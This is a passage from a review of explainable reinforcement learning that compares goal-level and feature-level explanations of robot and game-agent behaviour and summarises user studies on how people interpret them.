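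For each word i, the agent divides its attention among the 49 cells in its field of view. These shares, A_ij, add up to 1 and form a map for the word. The agent then calculates how spread out each map is, using Shannon entropy:

H_i = −Σ_j A_ij log A_ij

The more concentrated a word's map is, the more weight the word gets:

w_i = exp(−H_i) / Σ_k exp(−H_k)

Suppose the maps for "grey" and "ball" each mark a single cell, while those for "go", "to" and "the" are spread evenly over all 49 cells. The first two maps have an entropy of 0 and get a weight of about 0.485 each. The other three have an entropy of log 49 and get about 0.01 each. The agent adds up the weighted maps and multiplies what it sees in each cell by the result, so cells unrelated to the instruction have little effect.

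The agent learned all this from its task reward alone, without being told which word belonged to which object. It trained in a small room with four objects and was then tested in rooms of up to 12 by 12 cells with as many as 12 objects, over 100 episodes for each of five random seeds. In the hardest rooms, it succeeded about 90% of the time, and adding objects reduced its performance much less than that of an otherwise similar agent without the maps.

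The maps were fairly accurate. A map counted as correct for an object if the object's cell got at least half of an equal share of the word's attention. With two red objects in view, for example, each cell needed at least 0.25. Maps for colours met this threshold roughly 70 to 80% of the time. Maps for types of object had a consistent error, often placing the bright cell one step in front of the object. When neighbouring cells also counted, accuracy was between about 80% and just over 90%.

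The agent could evidently work with this shift, perhaps because its network mixes information from neighbouring cells before computing the maps. But the shift could mislead a person. In a crowded room, the cell in front of the grey ball might contain another object, and the map would then suggest that this object was the agent's target.

Attention maps are also easy to overinterpret. *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined a policy that could attend to 256 landmarks on its way to a goal. The policy attended to the area around the goal rather than working out a route through the landmarks. In two trained copies, the landmark nearest the goal got 2.52 and 1.85 times as much attention as chance would give it. The landmark on the best route got 1.59 and 1.43 times as much as chance, which on its own could be mistaken for route planning.

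### Different inputs at different stages

An explanation that averages over a whole task can hide the effect of a subgoal. The storeroom robot may rely on its record of visited shelves when it decides where to go next, and on its distance sensors when it passes the crate.

In *IMPACT-VLA*, Kim and Park (2026) measured how much each input mattered at different stages of a task for a simulated robot arm running OpenVLA-OFT. They divided one successful run of each task into phases wherever the arm's movement changed markedly. To calculate each input's Shapley value in each phase, they replaced inputs and reran the task from the start. The inputs were two cameras, the arm's own state and the instruction, and the measured outcome was whether the arm completed the task. The most important input changed between neighbouring phases in 25 of 30 tasks. In one group of ten tasks, the instruction mattered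 most near the start, while the wrist camera and the arm's own state became more important later.

The phases come from the arm's movements, so they don't always correspond to subgoals. Still, the results suggest that an engineer should ask which input matters at the current stage rather than overall.

As a robot completes each part of a navigation instruction, the words that influence it most should shift to the next part. Makowski, Gode and colleagues (2026), in *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on*, tested four policies by deleting words and measuring how much the planned path changed. They adapted the measure from *Embodied Interpretability* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which had used it to find influential image regions for robot arms. Words from the current part of the instruction tended to have more influence. However, only 34 to 51% of the most influential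 words, depending on the policy, were in the part that a human had marked as relevant.

Makowski and colleagues also replaced words with their opposites, starting from the beginning of the instruction. For two policies, later decisions stayed stable until the replacements reached later parts of the text, as expected of a robot that follows its directions in order. A third policy, NaVILA, was sensitive to the wording mainly at the start of a route. Highlighting the current part of the instruction would therefore explain the first two policies' decisions reasonably well, but NaVILA's poorly.

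### When the robot doesn't pursue its stated subgoal

A subgoal helps people to interpret an explanation only if it affects what the robot does. Zhou, Dong and Kao (2026), in *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning*, measured this effect in simulated robots that receive a goal as an input. They calculated how much the action changes when the goal changes slightly, and how much it changes when the robot's situation changes slightly:

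goal share = |∂a/∂g| / (|∂a/∂g| + |∂a/∂s|)

Policies trained on more distant goals had a lower goal share, even when the goal in the test was nearby, because a distant goal often gives little information about the next move. For example, a robot can place three objects in six different orders and end up with the same arrangement, so the final arrangement doesn't determine which object it should pick up first. A policy trained on many such goals can learn to rely on the robot's current situation instead of the goal.

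Policies trained by imitation on distant goals performed much worse than those trained on nearby goals, even when a perfect planner gave them a series of nearby subgoals. Policies trained with reinforcement learning were affected less. Training policies to copy the sensitivities of a policy trained on nearby goals improved results across 16 simulated environments, which suggests that the lost sensitivity contributed to the poor performance.

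Before displaying a subgoal as context, an engineer should therefore change it and check that the robot's action changes too. In the situation Rietz and colleagues examined, the robot passed this test, switching from south to east. Passing doesn't guarantee that the robot will reach the subgoal. *Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) describes a policy that reached one position from nearly every starting point but was often diverted on the way to a nearby one.

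Robots that take instructions in words can fail the test badly. Fang and colleagues found this in simulation, and Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) found it on real robots in *Encoded but Not in Control*. When asked for a different object in a familiar scene, π0.5 still went for the old one in 80.8% of attempts and for the requested one in 10.8%. For GR00T N1.7, the figures were 94.2% and 4.2%. Yet probes could identify the requested object from the networks' activations almost perfectly, so the information was present but rarely determined where the arm went.

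In one simulated example, the researchers changed the object named in the instruction from tomato sauce to BBQ sauce. The network's attention for the new words stayed on the tomato sauce, which the arm then picked up. A person who knew only the new instruction might think the arm was checking an object it had to avoid. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* found a similar weakness in π0.5, whose movement-generating part responded slightly more to changed verbs than to changed nouns.

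Training can make the requested object matter more. *APT* (2026) trains a policy in two stages, first without language and then with it. When the researchers named four different objects in turn in the same scene, the example attention maps concentrated on the named object each time. The researchers also counted how often the robot went for the right object, whether or not it picked it up. In the test with the largest difference between APT's policy and another policy, π0.5, APT's policy went for the right object 82% of the time, compared with 62% for π0.5.

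## Do people understand a learned agent better when shown both?

People who saw both a goal-level and a feature-level explanation of a game-playing agent described it better than people who saw neither. The researchers did not report whether those who saw both also did better than people who saw only the goal-level explanation. Reading both explanations took longer, and at some points in the game the people who saw both made the worst predictions.

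Few experiments have shown people both kinds of explanation. This section covers one that did and three that combined only one kind with scenes of the agent's behaviour. Those three help to show which parts of a combination are useful. All four used simulated games or driving.

### A test with four groups

Anderson and colleagues ran the most direct test, with 124 people at Oregon State University. None was a computer science major or had taken an AI course, but 78% had played at least ten hours of real-time strategy games, which resemble the game in the experiment.

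The agent was the one that seemed strangely fearful of damage to friendly units. It controlled a tank in the middle of a map with four quadrants, and at each decision it had to attack an object in one of them, such as a fort, a city or another tank. It gained points for damaging enemies and lost points for damage to itself or friendly units. After destroying its target, the tank moved to a new map with its remaining health. Attacking a big fort could therefore earn more points immediately but leave the tank weaker on the next map.

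Everyone saw the game and the agent's choices. The groups differed in what else they saw:

- *Control group* (31 people): nothing else.
- *Saliency group* (31 people): saliency maps for the agent's choice.
- *Reward group* (32 people): a bar chart of the agent's six reward components for each of the four possible attacks.
- *Combined group* (30 people): both.

The researchers made the saliency maps by changing one property of one object at a time and measuring how much a Q-value changed. For example, they turned a friend into an enemy, or altered a fort's health by 30%. This gave five maps, one each for health, size, tanks, whether an object was a friend or an enemy, and whether it was a city or a fort. The combined group had separate maps for each reward bar, in effect a picture of the table of features and rewards described earlier.

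Each session lasted two hours and covered 14 decisions. At each decision, people looked at the game, predicted which object the agent would attack and gave their reasons. They then saw the agent's choice and the explanation for it. To predict well, they had to apply what they had learned from earlier explanations. At the end, they described in their own words how the agent worked.

The researchers gave these descriptions 25 points for each of four ideas: that the agent acts consistently, that it maximises its score, that it attacks enemies rather than friends, and that it prefers large, healthy targets. Subtler observations earned up to 10 extra points each, and mistakes lost up to 15.

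### Was the combination better than reward bars alone?

The combined group's descriptions scored significantly higher than the control group's (p = 0.005, meaning a difference this large would occur about five times in a thousand if the explanations had no effect). When the researchers pooled the groups, the 62 people who had seen reward bars, with or without maps, scored significantly higher than the 62 who had not (p = 0.012). People who had seen saliency maps also scored somewhat higher than those who had not, but the difference was not significant at the usual 0.05 threshold (p = 0.086).

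Both the original paper and its longer journal version, *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020), conclude that people needed both explanations to do significantly better than the control group. Neither reports a comparison between the combined group's descriptions and the reward group's, so this conclusion doesn't prove that maps add something to reward bars. If the combined group had beaten the control group with p = 0.04 and the reward group had done so with p = 0.06, only the combined group's result would count as significant, although the two groups might have scored almost the same.

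Even a direct comparison would have been hard to interpret. The saliency group saw one row of maps and the combined group saw four, so the combined group had more detailed maps as well as the bars. Its advantage over the control group might come from having both kinds of explanation, from the extra detail, or from seeing which features affected which reward. The last would be encouraging for methods such as *BEERL* that tie features to rewards, but this experiment can't separate it from the others.

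The groups also differed in background, with engineering students making up 66% of the combined group and 39% of the control group. This probably doesn't explain the result, since the engineers in the combined group scored no better than its other members. Gaming experience may have mattered more. Experienced players tended to write better descriptions in the control group (a correlation of 0.44) and, less strongly, in the saliency group (0.31), but they had no advantage in the two groups with reward bars. Perhaps newcomers learned from the bars some of what experienced players already knew about strategy.

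### What each kind helped people to notice

Only eight of the 62 people who saw reward bars mentioned the agent's exaggerated fear of damaging its friends, and nobody else did. Reward bars also seem to have helped people recognise that the agent was maximising its score, since 36 of the 46 people who said so had seen them.

The evidence that saliency maps had a special strength is weaker. The agent became reckless towards the end of a task, when the tank was close to destruction. Fifteen participants pointed this out, and ten of them had seen the maps. But about half of all participants had maps, so we would expect seven or eight of the fifteen to have had them even if the maps made no difference.

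The agent ignored enemy tanks unless it had no other enemy to attack, whereas many people expected it to protect a friendly city from a tank. At one such decision, 77% of participants predicted the wrong target. At all three decisions with an enemy tank, both groups with reward bars predicted better than both groups without them. None of the six reward components was for tanks, which may have helped people realise that attacking one earned little.

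At the tenth decision, the agent attacked an enemy fort that was neither the healthiest nor the weakest available, and all 32 people in the reward group got it wrong. Random guessing would have produced about eight correct answers, so the reward bars may have steered people towards the wrong target. Anderson and colleagues think the choice depended on the tank's own health, and the saliency maps showed people that the agent was taking this into account. One person in the combined group reasoned that the agent would consider its own health and therefore choose a target that brought enough reward without too much damage to itself.

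That is how the combination is supposed to work. The group shown both explanations was the most accurate at this decision, but it did no better than guessing.

### The cost of showing both

At three other decisions, the sixth, ninth and eleventh, the combined group predicted worst and the control group best. At the sixth, a member of the control group correctly reasoned that the agent would attack the enemy with the least health. A member of the combined group tried to account in turn for the tank's health, which objects were friends or enemies, and a supposed preference for healthier enemies, and chose the wrong target.

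People had 12 minutes for the first decision and eight for each of the others. The combined group ran out of time 17 times (about 4% of its decisions), and the other three groups did so 10 times in total (less than 1% of theirs). The combined group also took longer on every decision than expected from adding the extra time that bars and maps each took on their own. However, that estimate assumes people read one row of maps, and this group had four.

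People who saw the reward bars without the maps reported significantly more mental effort on a standard workload questionnaire than the saliency group did (p = 0.007).

The combined group may also have made little use of the maps. People sometimes predicted an action by imagining the explanation they would see for it, for example by picking the target that would have the tallest reward bars. In the combined group, 91% of these imagined explanations were about the reward bars only, and just two people imagined both bars and maps. The researchers may have missed some uses of the maps, though, because someone who mentions that a fort is small and weak could have learned to look for this from either the maps or the game.

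No group's predictions improved with practice. The saliency group was the most accurate on five of the 14 decisions, and the two groups with reward bars were the most accurate on only five, including the three with tanks. Anderson and colleagues conclude that it is unclear whether reward bars helped people predict the agent, although the bars did help people describe it.

### Right, wrong and nearly right

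Part of the trouble may be how researchers mark predictions. Koujalgi, Anderson and colleagues (2024), in *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems*, argue that marking them as right or wrong hides differences between groups. In one of their experiments, 86 people predicted four moves by an agent playing a version of noughts and crosses with 36 squares. The numbers who predicted each move correctly were 10, 3, 3 and 80. When nearly everyone is wrong or nearly everyone is right, researchers can't show that one explanation is better than another.

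They propose giving partial credit, based on how the agent itself valued the action that a person predicted:

loss = V(action the agent chose) − V(action the person predicted)

At the storeroom robot's turn, south had a Q-value of 2.47 and west 0.39. Someone who predicted west would lose 2.08 points, while someone who predicted an action with a Q-value of −4 would lose 6.47. The second person evidently understands the robot less well, but ordinary marking would count both predictions as equally wrong.

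In the board game, the researchers also tried grading each prediction by where the agent ranked the chosen square among all 36. For two of the moves that almost everyone had got "wrong", most people now received high grades because they had picked squares the agent ranked near the top. But most people now had much the same grade, so the grades did little to distinguish between them.

Partial credit also depends on the agent's Q-values being sensible. For the strategy-game agent, partial credit would be based on the same Q-values that exaggerated the danger to friends.

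### Adding scenes of the agent's behaviour

An explanation of a single decision can't help much if it covers an unimportant one. A *strategy summary* is a small set of selected scenes that shows how an agent generally behaves. One method, HIGHLIGHTS, selects scenes in which the agent's choice makes a big difference to its expected reward. For the game Ms. Pacman, researchers measured this as follows:

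importance(s) = highest Q-value in s − second-highest Q-value in s

The original version subtracted the lowest Q-value instead. That worked badly in this game because the agents never used some of the nine possible actions, so their learned values for those actions meant little. After ranking the scenes, the method leaves out any that are too similar to one it has already picked. It then shows each chosen scene with a few moments before and after. For the storeroom robot, the summary would probably include the turn beside the crate but not a step along an empty aisle.

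A strategy summary shows what the agent does and leaves viewers to infer its goals, so it is neither a goal-level nor a feature-level explanation as this report uses the terms. The experiments below add strategy summaries to one kind of explanation or the other, but don't combine the two kinds.

Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021), in *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, combined HIGHLIGHTS with saliency maps. They recruited 133 people online and showed them clips of three Ms. Pacman agents. One agent had ordinary rewards, one earned points only for eating power pills, and one had a large extra penalty for getting caught by a ghost. Some people saw five clips selected by HIGHLIGHTS and others saw five picked at random. In each group, about half also saw saliency maps overlaid on the video in green.

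People picked up to three objects they thought mattered most to each agent's strategy, described the strategy, and chose which of two agents they would rather have play for them. On the question about objects, people who saw selected clips averaged 2.50 points, compared with 1.50 for people who saw random clips (p = 0.008).

Saliency maps had no significant benefit on any of the tasks. On the question about objects, they left the average for people with selected clips almost unchanged, at 2.55. With random clips, the average was only 0.73 with maps, about half the average without them. The researchers tested only for improvements, so they give no significance level for that drop. The maps came closest to a significant benefit in the comparison of two agents, where people with random clips picked the better agent 65% of the time with maps and 54% without (p = 0.062). On the written descriptions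 of strategy, people with selected clips averaged 2.13 points with maps and 1.50 without (p = 0.088).

Still, people seem to have learned different things from the maps and the clips. Those with maps were more likely to mention that the agents relied mainly on the area right around Pacman, while those with selected clips were more likely to identify an agent's goal. Most people who had maps didn't mention them when they justified their answers. In pilot tests, some people thought scattered highlights on a map meant the agent was good and considered a lot of information, when it had not yet learned what was important.

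The few participants who had experience of AI research or had taken an AI course seemed to benefit more from the saliency maps when comparing agents. Each group had only four or five such participants, so this is at most weak evidence that raw saliency maps suit engineers better than bystanders.

### Reward bars with summaries

If saliency maps are hard to interpret, reward bars might work better alongside the scenes. Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tested this combination with 127 people for a simulated highway and 159 for Ms. Pacman. They trained agents with different priorities. One driving agent earned 8 points for speeding up, 5 for changing lanes and 1 for moving to the right-hand lane. For each pair of rewards, people said which one the agent prioritised, or that it was indifferent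 between them.

Reward bars significantly improved the answers in both settings. When people weren't shown reward bars, scenes selected by HIGHLIGHTS helped them in Ms. Pacman but not in the highway setting. Overall, reward bars with selected scenes did not work significantly better than reward bars with randomly sampled scenes.

Septon and colleagues think the combination may have helped when an agent's priorities were close together. For the driving agent that preferred speed to lane changes by 8 points to 5, people shown bars and selected scenes were right 55% of the time, compared with 44% for people shown bars and random scenes. The margins of error overlap widely (41 to 69% and 34 to 54%), so the difference may be due to chance. In the corresponding Ms. Pacman example, accuracy with selected scenes was 30% without bars and 31% with them.

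People without bars watched short videos, while people with bars saw still images, because the researchers thought the charts would take some time to read. The bars helped even without video, but we can't tell from this experiment how well bars and videos would work together.

Another reason for caution about the bars is that the agents learned their reward components with HRA, the method that went wrong in Cliffworld. The bars show the numbers that the agents added up to choose actions, but those numbers may be unrealistic forecasts of the reward the agents would collect.

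### Seeing what would have happened otherwise

One later combination did beat each of its parts. Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, combined reward bars with a method called COViz, which works like this:

1. Let the agent take its preferred action in some situation and record what follows.
2. Go back to the same situation and make the agent take its second-best action instead.
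3. Let it follow its usual policy for another seven steps.
4. Show both outcomes in one video.

In the storeroom, a viewer would see the robot go round by the south while a second, differently coloured robot drove past the crate. The experiments used the simulated highway, and people again judged which of two rewards an agent cared about more. These were their average shares of correct answers:

| Explanation | First experiment | Second experiment |
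|---|---|---|
| Reward bars and alternative outcomes | 64% | 63% |
| Reward bars | 45% | 48% |
| Alternative outcomes | 42% | 40% |
| Strategy summary only | 31% | not tested |

In both experiments, the combination was significantly better than either part alone (p < 0.001), and the difference between the two parts was not significant. Each of the 115 participants in the first experiment saw only one type of explanation. The 49 people in the second saw all three main types, always with the combination last, so practice might have helped them with it. Practice is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the first experiment avoids this problem and had nearly the same result.

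The gain was largest for an agent that earned 8 points for being in the right-hand lane, 3 for changing lanes and 1 for high speed. A car has to change lanes to reach the right-hand lane, so those two priorities are hard to tell apart by watching.

As in the strategy game, however, people given both explanations seem to have had a fuller version of one of them, the reward bars. According to the paper's description, people with bars alone saw the rewards expected from the chosen action, while the combined display also showed those expected from the rejected action. People with the combined display could therefore compare the two actions reward by reward, as in a reward difference explanation. Some of the improvement may come from that comparison rather than from the video.

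In the second experiment, 53% of participants ranked the combination last, and one found it too confusing. The video of alternative outcomes was ranked first by 57%, although it led to the fewest correct answers. Ratings of confidence and satisfaction hardly differed between explanations, so, as Towers and colleagues also found, a designer can't rely on users' opinions to pick the explanation that works.

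### Did the questions favour reward bars?

Reward bars helped in most of these experiments, and saliency maps mostly didn't. The choice of questions may partly explain this. If people have to say whether an agent gives more weight to speed or to changing lanes, a chart with one bar for speed and another for lane changes nearly gives them the answer. Septon and colleagues suspect that reward bars were "too suited" to their task.

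How the researchers chose the correct answers adds to this problem. In Ms. Pacman, an agent's reward weights don't directly reveal its priorities, because the maze contains many more ordinary pills than power pills or ghosts. Septon and colleagues therefore based the answers on the agents' behaviour and Q-values. The reward bars display those same Q-values, so people who saw the bars had some of the information used to set the answers.

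The scoring in the strategy game has a similar weakness. A quarter of the basic marks were for saying that the agent maximises its score, and the tutorial had already introduced reward bars as the AI's prediction of its future score. The saliency maps had labels such as "size", "HP" (health) and "friend/enemy", which match two of the other ideas in the marking scheme. The combined group therefore saw labels for three of the four ideas. It may have understood the agent better or just had more of the right words to describe it. The researchers tried different weights for the extra points and deductions, which had little effect on the comparison, but they don't report doing the same for the four main ideas.

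Even the question about important objects in Ms. Pacman was largely about goals, though it sounds like a question about features. Apart from Pacman itself, people earned points for choosing the objects that an agent's rewards depended on, such as power pills. The agents seem to have paid more attention to the area around Pacman than to these objects, so an accurate saliency map might not help people find the expected answer.

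But this can't be the whole explanation, because people in Amitai and colleagues' first experiment judged fewer than half of the priorities correctly with reward bars alone, and the bars did not help significantly more than a video without any numbers.

One reason may be that a tall bar doesn't always mean a high priority. Suppose a driving agent earns 1 point for speed at each of the next 20 steps and 8 points for a single lane change two steps from now. With a discount factor of 0.9, the speed bar would be about 8.8 and the lane bar about 6.5. The speed bar is taller, although one lane change is worth eight times as much as one step at speed. If the agent would earn the same reward for speed whatever it did next, speed didn't affect the choice. To see this, a person needs the bars for the rejected action too.

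Questions about priorities are also natural ones to ask. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026) analysed 363 explanations written by people who were learning how robots behave. The most common kind referred to features of the environment, their costs and the trade-offs between them, which suggests that people were trying to work out the reward function. If people naturally think about robots this way, reward bars have a real advantage because they fit that way of thinking.

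Other experiments addressed different questions. Towers and colleagues asked people which goal an agent was pursuing but left the names of the reward sources off their chart, and the chart then helped much less. *xSRL* (2024) describes user studies of how well 270 people understood the safety of a mixture of safe and unsafe agents in a simulated navigation task. It tested explanations of single decisions, of overall behaviour and of both combined, so it doesn't pair goals with features either.

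None of these experiments tested whether the explanations help an engineer decide what to repair. The strategy-game agent's aversion to hitting its friends came closest, but that flaw was in the reward values, which reward bars already display. A better test of the combination would use two robots that both drive into the crate, one because a faulty sensor reports that the crate is far away and the other because the penalty is too small. The bar for the crate would be close to zero in both cases, so people with reward bars alone couldn't tell which robot needed a new sensor. A saliency map for that bar could help them, because changing the distance reading would change the crate value a lot in the robot with the faulty sensor and very little in the other.

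## How should both be presented to people working beside a robot?

People who work beside a robot probably need a short message about its current goal first, then feature-level details if they ask. Nobody seems to have tested this combination on a robot with learned behaviour. The evidence for each part comes from separate studies, many of which measured people's opinions of a robot rather than how well they understood it.

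### A warehouse robot that answers questions

Iucci's (2021) master's thesis, *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Risk Mitigation in Human-Robot Collaboration Scenarios*, combined two kinds of explanation for a small wheeled robot that shared a simulated warehouse with people. It belongs to the same project as a conference paper by Iucci, Hata and colleagues (2021), *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Human-Robot Collaboration*. A separate navigation program chose the route, and the learned policy only adjusted the robot's speed, multiplying it by one of 12 factors from 0 (stop) to 1.4. The reward had five components: distance from obstacles, speed, progress towards the goal, collisions, and whether the robot was turning towards the nearest obstacle.

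The goal-level explanation was a bar chart. For each decision, it showed the five rewards and their total for all 12 possible actions, 72 bars in all. A person could also pick two actions and compare them reward by reward. In one scene, the robot was driving fast towards an obstacle and barely slowed down, choosing a factor of 0.9 although 0.4 had the highest total.

The bars in the chart seem to show the points that the designer's reward function would have given each action, rather than the values the robot had learned. The robot picks the action with the highest learned value, so if the bars had shown those values, the chosen action would always have had the highest total. After training, it did in only 44% of decisions. In the others, an engineer could see that a different action would have earned more points, but not why the robot chose the one it took.

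The feature-level explanation was a set of rules in plain English. The program sorted situations into nine types by the robot's speed and the zone of the nearest obstacle. The zones were "critical" (within about 30 centimetres), "warning" (up to about 62 centimetres) and "safe" (farther away). The program found the robot's most frequent action in each type and merged types with the same action. A person could ask when the robot does something, what it does in a given situation, or why it didn't do something else.

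When queried for the whole policy, the program output rules under which the robot would stop for an obstacle in the critical zone and slow down for one in the warning zone. In the safe zone, it would keep its speed if it was slow and speed up otherwise. An engineer can see that the safe-zone rule is faulty, because a slow robot with nothing nearby should speed up. The rules for a version with very little training showed that it would speed up when it was already fast and an obstacle was in the critical zone, which is a more dangerous fault.

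A co-worker should be more careful with these rules. According to the thesis's counts, stopping was the most common of four types of action when an obstacle was in the critical zone, but the robot stopped in only 46% of those decisions and sped up in 15%. The robot was still learning when the program collected these records, so the finished robot may well have stopped more often. Even so, someone who heard "I will stop" and stepped in front of it would be taking a risk they didn't know about. Adding the percentage to the sentence would fix this.

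Iucci argues that the two methods build trust, but the thesis reports no test with users.

### Showing the goal first

Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2026), in *What Is My Robot Thinking?*, tested how much to show people, using a real robot arm and 25 participants. The participants steered the arm with a joystick while a computer guessed which object they wanted and helped them reach it. The arm's movement was a mixture of two commands:

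u = (1 − α) u_h + α u_r

Here u_h is the person's command, u_r is the computer's, and α grows as the computer becomes more confident in its guess. When the guess is wrong, the arm drifts towards the wrong object and the person has to steer against it.

The simplest display drew a box around the object the computer predicted the person wanted. A richer one drew boxes around all the candidates and gave a confidence score for each. One spoken version named only the most likely object, and another added confidence scores. Participants used each version to put groceries on a shelf and to sort recycling from a cluttered table.

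With each of the four kinds of feedback, the computer's guess matched the person's goal more of the time and changed less often than without feedback. The four did not differ significantly, so naming the goal was enough to improve coordination, and the extra detail had no measurable benefit. Only the single box significantly increased trust, and only in the sorting task, where the average rating rose from 4.56 to 5.52 out of 7.

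When people chose their favourite version, their answers depended on the task:

| Version | Shelving | Sorting |
|---|---|---|
| Single box | 24% | 48% |
| All boxes with confidence scores | 52% | 16% |
| Spoken, most likely object only | 12% | 16% |
| Spoken, with confidence scores | 0% | 8% |
| Computer's help without feedback | 8% | 4% |
| Joystick only | 4% | 8% |

One participant liked the confidence scores while shelving but didn't look at them while sorting. Belsare and colleagues conclude that a display should show less when the scene is more complicated.

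This is good evidence for showing a goal, but the display showed the computer's guess about the *person's* goal. A bystander in the storeroom wants to know the robot's own goal and has no joystick to correct it. The richer displays also added other possible goals, not sensor readings, so the study didn't test whether to show features.

Kerzel, Ambsdorf and colleagues (2022), in *What's on Your Mind, NICO?*, propose an order that does include features. In their example, someone asks NICO, a child-sized humanoid robot, to hand over a lemon:

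1. NICO makes a surprised face, which signals a problem without interrupting anyone.
2. It says that it can't identify the lemon.
3. If the person asks for more, a screen shows which objects the robot has recognised, and NICO describes the picture aloud.

Kerzel and colleagues want robots to use the least disruptive explanation that is sufficient, because a picture distracts people from the task and non-experts can easily misread it. They support the scheme with earlier experiments on NICO. In one, with 45 participants, people rated a robot that used non-verbal cues as more human-like and more animated. In another, people helped more actively with grasping practice when NICO itself told them what it was doing and what it needed. These experiments suggest that the individual levels can be useful, but none compared giving explanations in this order with giving them all at once.

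The best reason to hold back feature-level explanations is still that Anderson and colleagues found people were overloaded when shown both kinds together. Their experiment didn't let people ask for the second explanation, though, so it is only indirect evidence for showing features on request.

Waiting for a request also has a drawback, because people may not ask when they need to. Participants in Towers and colleagues' experiment were often confident in wrong answers, and people who are confident have little reason to ask. If the storeroom robot's distance sensor is failing, the robot should report it without being asked, because a co-worker who has just heard "going to the west shelf" has no reason to ask about sensors.

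### Speaking only when something changes

A robot that constantly announces its current subgoal quickly becomes tiresome. Fernandes and Sardinha (2026), in *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration*, found this in pilot tests with a simulated cooking game, in which a person and a learned agent prepare food together in a cramped kitchen. At every time step, the upper policy of the agent's hierarchical controller chose one of 12 subtasks, such as putting an onion in a pot, and showing every choice confused people.

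The researchers therefore limited announcements to four situations:

- The person was standing in the agent's way.
- The agent had chosen a subtask that was essential to the recipe.
- The agent had travelled a set distance since its last announcement.
- The agent had switched to a new subtask.

After each announcement, the agent stayed quiet for at least six seconds.

In the main experiment, 14 people got no announcements, 14 read them on the screen and 10 heard them. Everyone played four 80-second rounds. The average score was 125.0 without announcements and 114.2 with them, which is not a significant difference (p = 0.136), but with so few players the experiment could have missed a real effect. The published figures imply a 95% confidence interval from about 25 points worse with announcements to about 4 points better. A large benefit is therefore unlikely, at least for players like these,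 most of whom had a lot of gaming experience.

Scores rose by an average of 11.2 points per round for people who heard announcements, 8.0 for people who read them and 5.4 for people who got none. Fernandes and Sardinha suggest that the announcements may have helped people learn how the agent behaves. These differences were not significant either (p = 0.236). All three groups ended at a similar level, so the groups with announcements must have started lower, perhaps because the announcements distracted them in the first round.

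The agent also sometimes switched subtasks before finishing one, so a player might hear that it was about to put an onion in the pot and then see it do something else. People who heard the announcements tended to trust the agent less (p = 0.100). Fernandes and Sardinha think these mismatches may be one reason, although they didn't measure how common these were. A switch was supposed to trigger a new announcement, but if it came during the six seconds of silence, the announcement would have had to wait. It would probably be better to let corrections break the silence, or to announce a subtask only once the agent has kept to it for a moment.

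Neither experiment compared triggers with a constant display, but together they suggest different answers for speech and pictures. Belsare and colleagues' boxes were always on the screen and worked well, probably because people could look at them when they wanted to. People can't choose when to listen to speech in the same way, and one of their participants couldn't concentrate on the task because the spoken confidence scores were so distracting. But several players in the cooking game didn't notice the written announcements until later rounds. For the storeroom, it might make sense to project the current target onto the floor all the time and use speech only for a change of plan or a blocked path.

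It also seems better to explain a problem before it stops the robot. LeMasurier (2024) compared a system that predicted problems and explained them in advance with one that explained failures afterwards. People rated the advance explanations as more timely and easier to understand, and they trusted that system more. These results are again ratings, but a co-worker who is warned in advance can still move the crate.

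### Explaining why the robot didn't do what someone expected

If a co-worker expected the robot to go straight on, "I'm avoiding the crate" only partly explains the turn south. "Going straight on would take me right past the crate" compares the turn with the action they expected. Several studies support this kind of contrast. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a study of people working with artificial agents, highlights the benefits of such "what if" explanations and the shortcomings of confidence scores. In Amitai and colleagues' simulated highway, people learned most from reward bars combined with a video of the alternative.

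To make the comparison, the robot has to know what the person expected. Angelopoulos, Mangiacapra and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Transparency of Reinforcement Learning using Shielding for Human Preferences and Explanations*, dealt with this by asking people in advance. Each of their 26 participants placed obstacles and a goal on a grid and told a robot how they would like it to travel, for example by passing obstacles clockwise. The robot then learned to reach the goal under the supervision of a *shield*, a program that can replace one action with another:

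1. The robot picks an action.
2. If the action is unsafe, the shield replaces it with a random safe one.
3. If the person's preferred action is safe and has at least as high a Q-value, the shield uses that action instead.
4. If the shield has changed the robot's choice, the robot explains the difference.

The robot also gave an explanation when it couldn't take the preferred action. Each explanation compared the chosen action with what would have happened otherwise. The comparison came from the shield's own rules, so it was probably a faithful account of why the shield intervened, but it couldn't explain why the robot had learned those Q-values.

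Every participant saw four versions of the robot, with preferences only, explanations only, both, or neither. They rated how well they understood why it moved as it did, how well they understood what it would do next, and how closely it behaved as expected. The version with both scored significantly higher than the version with only explanations on all three ratings (p ≤ 0.002). It also scored higher than the version with neither on all three.

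Angelopoulos, Mangiacapra and colleagues (2025) conclude in *What is behind the curtain?*, the journal version of the study, that combining preferences with explanations makes a robot more transparent. The benefit of the explanations themselves is less certain. Adding them to a robot that already followed preferences significantly improved only one of three ratings, how far the robot behaved as expected (p = 0.037). Four versions and three ratings allow 18 comparisons, so a result like that could easily be chance. The researchers also reported no significant advantage for a robot that only gave explanations over one that neither gave explanations nor followed preferences.

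That may be because everyone had told the robot their preference, even in the versions that ignored it. A robot is unlikely to seem more predictable just because it explains why it didn't do what you asked. If the storeroom staff want the robot to pass on the south side of the crate, changing its behaviour may help them more than explaining it.

Contrastive explanations therefore have reasonable support, mainly from simulations and ratings. When the expected action is unknown, the robot can let the co-worker name one, as Iucci's program did. But co-workers are most likely to ask when the robot departs from its most frequent behaviour, and the program couldn't answer properly in those cases.

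### What co-workers and engineers need

The same explanation is unlikely to suit everyone. In *Evaluating human like explanations for robot actions*, people with little or no experience of AI rated explanations based on an action's chance of success higher than those based on Q-values. The ratings don't show whether the percentages were correct or whether people drew the right conclusions from them.

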